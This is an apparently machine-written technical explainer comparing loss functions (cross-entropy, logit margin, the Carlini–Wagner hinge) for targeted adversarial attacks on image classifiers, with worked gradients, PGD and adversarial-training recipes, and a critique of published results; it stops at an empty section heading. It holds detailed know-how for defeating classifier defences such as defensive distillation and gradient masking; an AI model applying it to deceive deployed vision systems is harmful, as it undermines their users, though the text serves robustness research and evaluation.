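# Loss functions for targeted adversarial examples and their use in adversarial training

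## Targeted attacks, logits and the min-max problem

A targeted adversarial example is an input, usually an image, changed slightly so that a classifier assigns it a wrong class chosen by the attacker. In an early demonstration, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) made AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, label randomly chosen photographs "ostrich" by making changes too small to notice (*Intriguing properties of neural networks*).

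Attackers find adversarial changes to an image by optimization. They choose a loss function that measures how far the classifier's output is from the output they want, compute its gradient with respect to the pixels, and adjust the pixels to reduce the loss. Adversarial training, a widely used defence, runs the same search during training and trains the model on the resulting inputs. The choice of loss therefore affects both how well an attack works and what a defended model learns.

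### Logits, probabilities and cross-entropy

The running example here is CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, dog, ship and truck. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels and three colour channels, so an input x is a list of 3,072 numbers, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A neural network turns x into ten scores, one per class. These scores are the logits, written z_i for class i, and the classifier's answer is the class with the largest one. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities:

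p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_10))

Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. Multiplying every logit by a constant above 1 raises the probability of the predicted class without changing which class is predicted.

Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to a class. For an input with true class y it is

L(x, y) = −log p_y = −z_y + log(exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_10))

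For example, a classifier might give a photograph of a cat a logit of 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 0 for each of the other eight classes, including ship. Softmax turns these logits into probabilities of 0.84 for cat, 0.11 for dog and 0.006 for ship. The cross-entropy is 0.17 if the label is cat, 2.17 if it is dog and 5.17 if it is ship.

An untargeted attack looks for a nearby input that the classifier gets wrong, so with this loss it tries to raise the 0.17. A targeted attack fixes a target class t beforehand, say ship, and tries to lower the 5.17. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that the targeted problem is strictly harder for the attacker, while a defender takes on the harder task by claiming robustness to untargeted attacks. Targets also make results easier to interpret on ImageNet, where many of the 1,000 classes are so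 similar that an untargeted attack can succeed with a minor change, such as from German shepherd to Doberman.

### Distance, budget and the two problems

Most work measures the size of a change using one of two norms of the perturbation δ = x′ − x, where x′ is the changed image. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, caution that no such metric matches human perception perfectly.

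The perturbation budget, epsilon (ε), is the largest norm the attacker may use. The usual L-infinity budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255. Image files store brightness in steps of 1/255, so each of the 3,072 values may move up or down by eight steps, about 3% of the full range. Papers also write this budget as 8 (on a 0 to 255 scale) or, with rounding, as 0.031. An epsilon value can be interpreted only if its norm is known. A perturbation that changes every value by the full 8/255 has an L2 norm of about 1.74, while *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020) sets its L2 budget at 128/255, or about 0.5.

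Attackers pose the search in two ways. They can ask for the smallest change that succeeds:

minimize ‖x′ − x‖ such that the classifier assigns t to x′

Or they can fix the budget and ask whether any change within it succeeds, which in practice means

minimize L(x′, t) such that ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

In both cases the pixels must stay between 0 and 1. The smallest-change problem gives a distance for each image, and an exact solution would answer the fixed-budget question for every epsilon. But exact solutions are infeasible to compute for large networks, and adversarial training needs only the fixed-budget version.

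### From L-BFGS to projected gradient descent

Szegedy and colleagues worked on the smallest-change problem. The condition "the classifier assigns t" gives an optimizer no slope to follow, so they moved it into the objective as a penalty. In the form in which Carlini and Wagner restate it, the task becomes

minimize c · ‖x′ − x‖₂² + L(x′, t), with every pixel between 0 and 1

Szegedy and colleagues solved this with box-constrained L-BFGS, an optimizer that estimates curvature from recent gradients and keeps each variable within set limits. A large constant c keeps the image close to the original but may leave it short of the target class, while a small c reaches the target with a larger change. The attacker therefore repeats the whole optimization for several values of c, chosen by bisection or a similar search, and keeps the successful image closest to the original. The method would be exact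 for a convex loss. Neural networks are not convex, so the result is an approximation, but it worked for every network and sample they studied. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, changes with a root-mean-square size of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero, whereas random noise with a standard deviation of 1 still left about half the digits correctly classified.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced this costly search with a single step. Their reasoning starts from a linear model that computes the dot product w · x. A perturbation δ changes the output by w · δ. Under an L-infinity budget the best the attacker can do is to move every input value by the full ε in the direction of the sign of its weight. If the n weights have average magnitude m, the output grows by ε·m·n. For a CIFAR-10 image at 8/255 that comes to about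 96 times m, even though no value has moved by more than 3%. Random signs would mostly cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same trick to work, with the gradient of the loss in place of w. The result is the fast gradient sign method:

untargeted: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

targeted: x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, t))

The untargeted single-step attack increases the cross-entropy loss for the true class, while the targeted one decreases the loss for the target class. Each requires one gradient computation. With a large perturbation budget of 0.25, the untargeted attack made a network misclassify 89.4% of MNIST images.

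A single large step relies on the gradient at the original image staying accurate all the way to the edge of the budget. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) took many small steps, recomputing the gradient each time and clipping every pixel to within ε of its original value and to the valid range. On a 0 to 255 scale, they moved each pixel by 1 per step and took the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε steps, which gives ten steps for a budget of 8. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) reported ImageNet error rates of 63% to 69% for the one-step untargeted attack and more than 99% for an iterated attack aimed at the least likely class. Both figures count all misclassifications, so the second doesn't measure how often the iterated attack produced its target class.

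Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is this iterated method in more general form, and Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, combined it with a random start. A targeted L-infinity version runs as follows:

1. Start at x plus random noise drawn from the allowed budget.
2. Compute the gradient of L(x′, t) with respect to the current image x′.
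3. Subtract α times the sign of that gradient, where α is the step size.
4. Project the result back into the budget, which for L-infinity means clipping each value to within ε of the original, and clip to the valid pixel range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, and start again from fresh noise if time allows.

An untargeted attack uses y in place of t and adds the step instead of subtracting it. Under an L2 budget, the projection shrinks any perturbation that exceeds the budget, and the step usually follows the gradient divided by its L2 norm. Under an L∞ budget of 8/255, a pixel needs eight steps of 2/255 to cross its allowed interval.

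To test how much the starting point matters, Mądry and colleagues ran untargeted PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of five images per dataset. The end points lay far apart, but their cross-entropy values were tightly clustered, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that a model robust to PGD would be robust to any attack that uses only gradients. The evidence is narrower than the conjecture because it covers only one loss, and they acknowledged that PGD might have missed isolated maxima with much higher loss.

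### Choosing the target class

The success rate of a targeted attack depends heavily on how the target class is chosen. Carlini and Wagner use three conventions, named from the attacker's point of view. In the average case, the attacker picks a wrong class at random. In the best case, the attacker tries every wrong class and reports the result for the easiest one. The worst case reports the result for the hardest. Suppose that, within the budget, an attack can make the classifier label a cat photograph as a dog, a deer or a frog, but not as any of the other six wrong classes. The best-case attack then succeeds, the worst-case attack fails, and the average-case attack succeeds one time in three.

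Finding the best and worst cases on CIFAR-10 takes nine runs per image. On ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner sampled 100 target classes to save time, so their best and worst cases there are approximate. Kurakin and colleagues used less computation by targeting only the class to which the model gives the lowest probability on the clean image. This tends to produce striking errors, such as a dog labelled as an airplane, but the least likely class is not necessarily the hardest to reach.

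For a perfect attacker, the best-case targeted attack and the untargeted attack succeed on the same images, because an image is vulnerable if the attacker can reach at least one wrong class. In practice, an untargeted attack is a faster and often less accurate substitute for trying every target. A defence therefore looks better against random targets than it would against the best case, and the two figures are not comparable.

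### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the training images small. Mądry and colleagues put an attacker inside that average:

minimize over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The bracketed term is the inner maximization, which searches for the perturbation of each image that raises the loss most under the current weights. The outer minimization adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on those perturbed images. The inner attack here is untargeted because the defender wants the model to classify each image correctly, whichever class an attacker might target.

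One step of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, with the settings that Gowal and colleagues used in 2020, goes like this:

1. Draw a batch of 128 images with their labels.
2. Give each image a random starting perturbation within 8/255.
3. Run ten PGD steps of size 2/255 that raise the cross-entropy of the true class, leaving the weights alone.
4. Freeze the resulting perturbations and compute the cross-entropy on the perturbed images, still with their true labels.
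5. Take the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights, and update the weights.

The next batch gets new perturbations, computed against the updated weights. Each update needs eleven forward and backward passes through the network, whereas ordinary training needs one.

Step 5 is not obviously sound, because it ignores how the worst perturbation shifts when the weights change. Mądry and colleagues justify it with Danskin's theorem, which implies that for a continuously differentiable loss, the gradient at an exact inner maximizer gives a direction that lowers the min-max objective. Neither condition holds here, because common network components have kinks and PGD finds only approximate maximizers. The justification therefore rests partly on their experiments, in which the loss on perturbed training images fell steadily.

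The robustness gained from adversarial training depends heavily on the strength of the inner attack. Goodfellow and colleagues trained an MNIST network on an equal mix of clean and fast-gradient-sign examples, which reduced its error on the latter from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues later found that, at large perturbation budgets, networks trained on one-step examples overfit to them and showed no robustness to PGD. With PGD in the inner loop, their wide CIFAR-10 network kept 45.8% accuracy against a 20-step attack at 8/255, but its accuracy on clean images was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture after ordinary training.

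### Why the error count needs a substitute

The defender wants the model to make as few mistakes as possible. For a single image, the error count is 0 if the true class has the largest logit and 1 otherwise. In the cat example, an attack could raise dog's logit from 3 to 4.9 without changing the count, which would become 1 only when dog's logit passed cat's. The count's gradient is zero almost everywhere, so an attacker can't use it to decide how to change the pixels, and a trainer can't use it to decide how to change the weights. Both therefore replace the count with a differentiable function called a surrogate loss.

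Cross-entropy suits the trainer because it is an upper bound on the classification error, counted as 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. Whenever the classifier errs, the true class has a probability of at most one half, so cross-entropy with a base-2 logarithm is at least 1, and it is never negative. A low average cross-entropy therefore guarantees a low error rate. The attacker, however, tries to increase the loss. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Latorre and colleagues, 2023) argues that raising an upper bound on the error need not cause an error, which is one reason why cross-entropy can fail as an attack loss.

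A low bound guarantees the trainer few errors, but the model with the lowest surrogate loss may not have the fewest. A surrogate is consistent if minimizing it always minimizes the error too. Cross-entropy is consistent in ordinary classification, but *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (2023) cites a proof that no convex surrogate is consistent when an attacker can perturb the inputs. In practice, the bound also covers only the perturbations that the inner search found.

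### Upper bounds and gradient masking

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. An image is vulnerable if any attack within the budget succeeds, so one that survives a particular attack may still be vulnerable to another with a different loss or more steps. Measured accuracy is therefore an upper bound on accuracy against the strongest possible attack within the budget. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network scored 56.1% against the fast gradient sign method, 50.0% against seven PGD steps and 45.8% against twenty. In *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) later lowered the measured accuracy of the CIFAR-10 model on the Mądry group's public leaderboard to 44.03%.

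In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) re-tested PixelDefend, a defence that cleans up an image before classifying it. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 8/255 fell from 75% to below 10% under an attack that estimates gradients from the model's outputs alone.

A common cause of such collapses is gradient masking, in which the model's gradients do not point towards nearby adversarial examples, so an attack that follows them misses those examples. A defence can cause it by including a step that has no derivative, by randomizing its computation so that each gradient is noisy, or by chaining so many computations that the gradient vanishes or explodes. Softmax saturation can also cause it, when the top class leads by so much that the loss and its gradient round to zero. Athalye and colleagues examined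 nine defences from a major 2018 machine learning conference and found masking of this sort in seven, then broke six of those completely and one partially. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) describes a more recent case, where the loss surface had so many spikes that plain gradient descent was unlikely to find adversarial examples. Turning off the defence's randomness made the surface much smoother.

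Adversarial training does not rule out masking. One model that Gowal and colleagues trained in 2020 scored 71.08% against 20 steps of PGD on cross-entropy, but only 60.63% against a stronger suite that included AutoAttack (a standard set of attacks) and attacks on differences of logits. The suite also used more steps and restarts, so the drop of about ten points is not due to the change of loss alone.

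## Choosing the attack loss: cross-entropy or logit margin

An attack changes pixels, but its loss depends on the pixels only through the logits. By the chain rule, the gradient that the attack follows is

∇ₓ L = Σ_i (∂L/∂z_i) · ∇ₓ z_i

The network determines the terms ∇ₓ z_i, which describe how each logit responds to each pixel, while the attacker's loss sets only the weights ∂L/∂z_i. These weights are easy to derive by hand and explain much of why one loss succeeds where another fails.

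### The gradients at the logits

Write L_k for the cross-entropy of class k:

L_k = −z_k + log(exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_n))

The first term has derivative −1 with respect to z_k and 0 with respect to every other logit. The derivative of the second term with respect to z_i is exp(z_i) divided by the sum of exponentials, which is the probability p_i. Therefore

∂L_k/∂z_i = p_i − 1 if i = k, and p_i otherwise

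The margin z_t − z_y has an even simpler gradient, which is 1 for the target logit, −1 for the true logit and 0 for the rest.

Take a classifier with three classes and logits (10, 4, 0), with the true class first and the target second. Softmax gives probabilities of 0.9975, 0.0025 and 0.00005. The gradients are about

- (−0.0025, 0.0025, 0) for untargeted cross-entropy, L_y
- (0.9975, −0.9975, 0) for targeted cross-entropy, L_t
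- (−1, 1, 0) for the margin, z_t − z_y

The targeted attack lowers its loss, so the signs of its weights flip when it takes a step. All three attacks then reduce the true logit and increase the target logit. The targeted cross-entropy attack uses almost the same weights as the margin attack, while the untargeted attack's weights are about 400 times smaller.

The picture reverses once the attack has succeeded. This table follows the same classifier as the target overtakes the true class:

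| Logits (true, target, other) | Untargeted cross-entropy | Targeted cross-entropy | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 4, 0), start | (−0.0025, 0.0025, 0) | (0.9975, −0.9975, 0) | (−1, 1, 0) |
| (7, 7, 0), boundary | (−0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0.5, −0.5, 0) | (−1, 1, 0) |
| (4, 10, 0), target reached | (−0.9975, 0.9975, 0) | (0.0025, −0.0025, 0) | (−1, 1, 0) |

In general, the untargeted weights scale with 1 − p_y and the targeted weights with 1 − p_t. Untargeted cross-entropy therefore loses its gradient at the start on images that the model classifies with high confidence, which can stop an attack before it begins. Targeted cross-entropy loses its gradient only once the model is confident in the target class, so this can only stop the attack from going further than it needs to. Discussions of why cross-entropy fails often conflate these two cases.

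A small gradient is not always a problem. PGD under an L-infinity budget uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient, so dividing the whole gradient by 400 does not change the step. The attack loses information when the computer rounds the weights to zero. In 32-bit arithmetic, p_y rounds to exactly 1 when the true logit leads by about 17, so the weight on the true logit becomes zero. The other classes' probabilities round to zero at a lead between 87 and 104, depending on how the hardware handles very small numbers. Beyond that point, the gradient of untargeted cross-entropy is zero and gives the attacker no direction.

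### The margin as a difference of two cross-entropies

The logarithm of a probability is its logit minus the log-sum term, which is the same for every class. Subtracting one class from another removes that term:

z_t − z_y = log p_t − log p_y = L_y − L_t

In the example, L_y is 0.0025 and L_t is 6.0025, so L_y − L_t = −6, which equals the logit margin 4 − 10. An attacker who raises the margin therefore raises the untargeted cross-entropy and lowers the targeted one, with equal weight. When one loss's gradient is small, the other's is close to full strength.

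The margin thus contains no information that exact probabilities lack. Logits are useful in practice because computers round probabilities. If two classes have logits of 400 and 1,000, an attacker can subtract one from the other, but can't recover the difference from the probabilities, which the computer stores as 0 and 1.

Targeted cross-entropy can also be written in terms of logit differences:

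L_t = log(1 + Σ_{i≠t} exp(z_i − z_t))

When a single rival class dominates, cross-entropy is a smooth function of the margin that flattens out as the target's logit rises above the rival's. When there are several strong rivals, minimizing it pushes down each rival's logit in proportion to that class's probability. In the earlier ten-class example, the classifier gave a photograph probabilities of 0.84 for cat and 0.11 for dog, so a cross-entropy attack targeting ship pushes down those two logits with weights 0.84 and 0.11. The margin between ship and cat doesn't include dog's logit, so dog may become the top class once cat's logit has fallen far enough.

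### The Carlini–Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner avoid that problem by comparing the target with whichever other class currently has the largest logit. Their L2 attack looks for the smallest change that succeeds, by solving

minimize ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · f(x′)

f(x′) = max( max_{i≠t} z_i − z_t , −κ )

The constant c balances the loss against the distance, as in Szegedy and colleagues' formula, but here it multiplies the loss instead of the distance, so the image doesn't reach the target class if c is too small. If c is very large, the first steps go in whatever direction reduces f fastest, regardless of distance. Carlini and Wagner therefore use a binary search to find the smallest c that succeeds. They found that the resulting distance was within 5% of the distance for the best possible c in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%.

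The outer maximum makes f a hinge. When the confidence parameter κ is 0, f decreases until the target logit equals the largest other logit, then stays at zero. After that, only the distance term has a gradient, so the objective no longer pushes the image away from the original.

A one-dimensional example shows why this helps. Suppose that after moving a distance d, the gap between the two logits is 6 − 6d, so the boundary lies at d = 1. Minimizing d² + c · max(6 − 6d, 0) gives exactly d = 1 for every c of at least 1/3. With two-class targeted cross-entropy in place of the hinge, the minimum lies at d = 1 only when c = 2/3. Multiplying that c by ten moves the minimum to about d = 1.43, which is 43% too far. A careful search over c would find the right distance with either loss, but with the hinge a rough search is enough. The choice of c matters more in real networks than in this example.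 Even with the hinge, Carlini and Wagner found that the attack became less effective as c grew past 1, though it always succeeded.

Setting κ above 0 makes the attack continue until the target's logit exceeds every other logit by κ. At κ = 20, the target class must become about 500 million times as probable as any other. The weights on the two logits stay at full size until then, whereas the weights of targeted cross-entropy would have shrunk to about two billionths. Because κ is measured in logits, the same value is easier to reach on a network whose logits are large.

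Carlini and Wagner tried three ways of keeping every pixel between 0 and 1:

- clipping the image after each step, which interferes with optimizers that carry momentum from one step to the next
- clipping inside the loss, which can leave a pixel stranded outside the range with a gradient of zero
- a change of variables, x′ = ½(tanh(w) + 1), where the optimizer adjusts w

Tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so any value of w gives a valid pixel. They chose the third method for their L2 attack and solved the problem with Adam, an optimizer that adapts its step size for each variable. Plain gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum found equally good solutions but took longer.

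### Seven objectives compared

Carlini and Wagner tested seven candidates for f on 1,000 random instances before settling on the hinge over logits. They used 20 binary-search steps for c and 10,000 Adam steps for each value of c. The table gives their MNIST results for randomly chosen targets with the tanh change of variables. Here p_m and z_m are the largest probability and the largest logit among the classes other than t, (e)⁺ is the larger of e and 0, and softplus(e) = log(1 + exp(e)) is a smooth version of (e)⁺.

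| Objective | Formula as printed | Mean L2 distance | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | −L_t + 1 | 4.35 | 100% |
| f2 | (p_m − p_t)⁺ | 3.22 | 44% |
| f3 | softplus(p_m − p_t) − log 2 | 3.47 | 44% |
| f4 | (0.5 − p_t)⁺ | 4.03 | 55% |
| f5 | −log(2p_t − 2) | 3.58 | 100% |
| f6 | (z_m − z_t)⁺ | 3.47 | 100% |
| f7 | softplus(z_m − z_t) − log 2 | 3.53 | 100% |

The distances cover successful attacks only. The low figure for f2 is therefore an average over the 44% of instances where it worked, which were probably the easier ones, and it doesn't show that f2 is better than f6.

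In Carlini and Wagner's experiments, cross-entropy (f1) reached every target, at a mean distance 25% greater than the hinge over logits (f6). The gap was 27% for the easiest target class and 29% for the hardest. These gaps are much smaller than the threefold difference in quality that Carlini and Wagner describe between the best and worst objectives, although they single out cross-entropy as the worst. The failures to reach a target came from f2, f3 and f4, which all use probabilities without taking a logarithm.

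The search over c also used up to 200,000 gradient steps per image and target. The experiment measures which loss gives the smallest distance under those conditions, not which loss succeeds more often within a fixed ten or twenty steps, as in adversarial training.

### Testing the explanation

Carlini and Wagner attribute the poor results of f1 and f4 to tiny gradients at the start of optimization. They moved in a straight line from each image to its adversarial version and found that the target logit rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. The target's probability therefore follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat near the original image. With a loss that has the same slope, c must be huge for the image to change at all. Once the image leaves the flat region, the gradient grows quickly, and because c is so large, the distance term then has almost no effect. They measured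 an average c of about a million for f4, and the average gradient of f1 grew from 2⁻²⁰ at the original image to 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example.

This account fits the losses on probabilities but not targeted cross-entropy. For f4, the weight on the target logit has size p_t(1 − p_t), which grows a hundredfold, from 0.0025 at logits of (10, 4, 0) to 0.25 at the boundary. The weight for f2 grows by a similar factor. For targeted cross-entropy, the weight falls from 0.9975 to 0.5 over the same path. The gradient of untargeted cross-entropy does grow, from almost nothing to one half.

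Two of the printed formulas also appear to have sign errors, which adds to the doubt. Minimizing f1 as printed would raise the target's cross-entropy and drive the image away from the target class. In f5, the quantity 2p_t − 2 is never positive, so its logarithm is undefined. The first draft of the paper defined the seven objectives for untargeted attacks, with f1 = 1 − L_y and f5 = −log(2 − 2p_y), where both signs are correct. Rewriting the formulas for a target class probably introduced the errors.

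The natural correction to f1 is L_t minus a constant, and the natural correction to f5 is −log(2p_t), which equals L_t − log 2. The corrected functions differ only by a constant, so they have the same gradient and should have given the same distances, but the reported means are 4.35 for f1 and 3.58 for f5. At least one row must therefore come from some other function. The f5 row is the better candidate for targeted cross-entropy, because it nearly matches the f7 row, and f7 is almost identical to L_t − log 2 whenever one competing class dominates. If so, targeted cross-entropy gave distances only about 3% larger than the hinge over logits did. The printed formulas aren't enough to confirm this, but they make the 25% figure unreliable as evidence against targeted cross-entropy.

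The first draft's results support the same reading. In its untargeted comparison, also on 1,000 instances, cross-entropy (f1) had a mean distance of 2.03, while f5 and the logit hinge (f6) both had 1.11. There f5 is a logarithmic loss on the combined probability of all the wrong classes, and its weight on the true logit starts at p_y, or 0.9975 in the running example. So a loss built on log-probabilities matched the logit hinge when its initial gradient was strong. But untargeted cross-entropy also has no lower limit when minimized, as the draft emphasizes, so the optimizer can keep reducing it by moving far beyond the boundary. The comparison can't separate this effect from that of a weak initial gradient.

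### How the margin attack defeated defensive distillation

The logit margin owes much of its reputation to its success against defensive distillation, a defence that Nicolas Papernot and colleagues proposed in 2015. It modifies softmax by dividing every logit by a temperature T:

p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

The defender trains a first network at a high temperature T and records its probabilities for each training image. The defender then trains a second network of the same size to reproduce those probabilities, also at temperature T. To classify new images, the defender sets the temperature back to 1.

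During training, the second network compensates for the division by making its logits about T times larger, and they stay that large when T returns to 1. Carlini and Wagner measured a mean total logit size (the sum of absolute values) of 482 in a network trained at T = 100, compared with 5.8 in an ordinary network. Multiplying the running example by 100 gives logits of (1000, 400, 0). In 32-bit arithmetic, the probabilities are then exactly 1, 0 and 0, and the gradient of untargeted cross-entropy is exactly zero, so the defence masks its gradients. In the original tests on MNIST, the success rate of an existing attack fell from 91% at T = 1 to 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100.

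That attack was JSMA, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, which changes a few pixels at a time by a large amount. Using logits instead of probabilities does not guarantee success. One version of JSMA uses the logits directly, and it failed too, because it gives every logit equal importance and distillation magnifies irrelevant differences between them. For example, if changing a pixel would raise the target logit by 10 but raise the least likely class's logit by 15, the attack does not change that pixel, even though the least likely class has no chance of becoming the prediction.

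Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, repaired the attack by switching from logits to probabilities. They divided the logits by T before applying softmax, and this correction of scale was enough to restore the gradients and make a probability-based attack work again. They also simplified the rule for selecting pixels. The modified attack reached its target on 96.4% of MNIST images and changed 36.4 pixels on average. On an ordinary network it succeeded 86% of the time with 45 pixels changed, although they caution that they had tuned it for distilled networks.

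The margin attack did not need this correction, because its weights stay at −1 and 1 whatever the size of the logits. It reached every target on distilled MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks under all three norms that Carlini and Wagner tested. Across temperatures from 1 to 100, they found almost no correlation (−0.05) between temperature and the mean distance to an adversarial example on MNIST.

Carlini and Wagner concluded that defensive distillation adds almost no value, although the mean L2 distance for random targets rose from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. These increases were small in absolute terms, and the attack still never failed.

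They also used the confidence parameter κ to attack a distilled network without needing its gradients. They generated adversarial images on an ordinary network with a high κ, then presented them to the distilled one. At κ = 40, nearly all of the images fooled the distilled network, whereas κ = 20 had been enough for images to transfer between two ordinary networks.

### Was it the loss or the targeting?

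In *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn*, Katzir and Elovici (2019) dispute the usual account of this success. They argue that the Carlini–Wagner attack beat distillation because it was targeted, and that its special loss and optimizer were unnecessary. Their proof uses the cross-entropy gradients derived above. As distillation pushes p_y towards 1, the untargeted weight p_y − 1 goes to 0, while the targeted weight p_t − 1 goes to −1.

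To test this, they trained a small network to distinguish two MNIST digits and distilled it at T = 30. The distilled network resisted the untargeted fast gradient sign method and its iterative version. The targeted versions of both attacks, which use ordinary cross-entropy, fooled it, as did the Carlini–Wagner attack.

With only two classes, pushing an image out of one class also pushes it into the other, and Katzir and Elovici had expected targeted and untargeted attacks to behave alike. The untargeted attack weights the two logits by (1 − p_y) · (−1, 1) and the targeted attack by p_y · (−1, 1). The signs match, so in exact arithmetic a sign-based attack would take identical steps in both cases. The difference Katzir and Elovici observed must therefore come from rounding, which makes the two-class test informative.

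The experiment covers only two digits and one simple architecture, and it presents its results as plots of logits, without success rates. Katzir and Elovici also did not try an untargeted attack on the margin, which would have separated the two explanations. The untargeted margin also weights the logits by −1 and 1 from the start, so that attack should succeed too. They write that the Carlini–Wagner attack has no untargeted variant, but Carlini and Wagner report untargeted results on ImageNet. On a distilled network, either targeting or using the margin can keep the gradient from vanishing.

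Carlini and Wagner report that the older L-BFGS attack, which also lowers the cross-entropy of a target class, failed on distilled networks because its gradients were zero, although according to the formula the weight on the target logit should have been −1. This is probably because the software computed the probability before taking the logarithm. In that case p_t is stored as 0 with a derivative of 0, so no gradient reaches the logits. Software that combines softmax and logarithm in one step works from the logits and returns −1. An attacker who uses targeted cross-entropy should therefore give the loss function logits.

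Katzir and Elovici argue that a network that blocked targeted attacks would be unable to learn, because these attacks use the same kind of gradient as training does. This conclusion is much broader than their proof, which concerns only the gradient at the logits. The pixel gradient also depends on how strongly each logit responds to each pixel, and a defender can reduce that response. Adversarially trained networks resist many attacks that have full access to their gradients, and they still learn, though more slowly and with some loss of clean accuracy.

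### Speed and distance on ImageNet

If targeted cross-entropy starts with a full-strength gradient, it should reach its target quickly. *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues, 2020) tested this on ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet classifier, with 1,000 adversarial examples for each of four methods. The methods used the gradient of targeted cross-entropy, the sign of that gradient, the gradient of the target logit alone, and a two-logit margin with κ = 20.

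They ran the comparison twice. The first time, they multiplied every gradient by the same constant, as attackers commonly do. The second time, they rescaled each step so that the absolute changes to all pixels added up to the same total. The table shows the mean number of steps before the classifier's prediction changed to the target:

| Method | Same multiplier | Same total change per step |
|---|---|---|
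| Cross-entropy | 114 | 55 |
| Sign of cross-entropy gradient | 80 | 116 |
| Target logit alone | 134 | 80 |
| Two-logit margin | 126 | 95 |

Once the steps were equal in size, the sign method went from the fastest of the four to the slowest. It had looked fast because taking the sign turns even small gradient values into full-sized steps. Cross-entropy was now the fastest and needed the smallest total L2 change. The margin was the slowest of the three methods that keep the gradient's actual values, but its computing time was nearly the same as cross-entropy's, at 5.8 seconds for 250 steps compared with 5.6. Ozbulak and colleagues attribute the slowness of the full Carlini–Wagner attack to its extensive search for the smallest perturbation.

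Their mathematical analysis agrees with the weights in the running example. While the model is confident in the original class, the cross-entropy gradient is approximately the gradient of that class's logit minus the gradient of the target's. This is the margin gradient with its sign reversed, so it doesn't explain the gap between 55 and 95 steps. One possible explanation is that cross-entropy pushes down many rival classes at once, while the margin pushes down one at a time, and ImageNet has 999 of them. Another is that they implemented the margin with adjustable multipliers on the two logits to obtain a lead of 20, which makes it a different function from a plain z_t − z_y.

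The result also depends on which measure of step size is held equal. Among steps with the same total absolute change, one that spreads the change evenly over all pixels has the smallest L2 length, so the sign method took shorter steps in L2 than its competitors. Its change per pixel was also far smaller than an L-infinity budget would allow, so the experiment provides little evidence about how the sign method performs inside PGD.

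The number of steps also varied widely between images, with standard deviations of 28 for cross-entropy and 52 for the margin. The experiment counts steps on an undefended model. It doesn't report how often each loss succeeds within a fixed budget, or how any of them performs on an adversarially trained network.

Once the classifier gave the target class a probability above 0.9, the cross-entropy gradient faded and the target logit stopped rising, while the logit-based losses continued to increase it. This weakness doesn't matter if the attacker only needs to fool the model being attacked, but it does matter for examples that must transfer to another model.

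### Choosing a loss for a fixed budget

Most of this evidence concerns finding the smallest perturbation or crossing the boundary quickly. Some of the differences between the two losses disappear when PGD is used with a fixed budget. There is no constant c to balance, because the projection controls the size of the perturbation. Overshooting the boundary is harmless, because every image within the budget is equally acceptable. Under an L-infinity budget, the update uses only the sign of the gradient, so the gradient's overall size has no effect.

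The remaining differences between the two losses are the gradient's direction and whether it rounds to zero. For a fixed target with one strong competing class, targeted cross-entropy and the margin have gradients in almost the same direction until the target is well ahead. Carlini and Wagner's results under the L-infinity norm are consistent with this. They compared their attack with iterated gradient sign steps on targeted cross-entropy, searching for the smallest budget at which the simpler attack succeeded. For random targets on CIFAR-10, both attacks reached every target, at mean distances of 0.013 for theirs and 0.014 for the simpler one. On ImageNet, the distances were 0.006 and 0.01, with success rates of 100% and 99%. The attacks also use different optimizers, so the gap can't be attributed to the loss alone.

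The choice matters more for an untargeted attack. If a model is very confident on clean images, the cross-entropy gradient can round to zero at the first step, while the margin between the strongest wrong class and the true class still gives their logits weights of 1 and −1. An evaluator can check for this by counting the images whose pixel gradient is exactly zero before the first step. If there are many, high robust accuracy under untargeted cross-entropy may be due only to rounding, and the evaluator should repeat the attack with the margin or with rescaled logits.

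## Correcting for the scale of a model's logits

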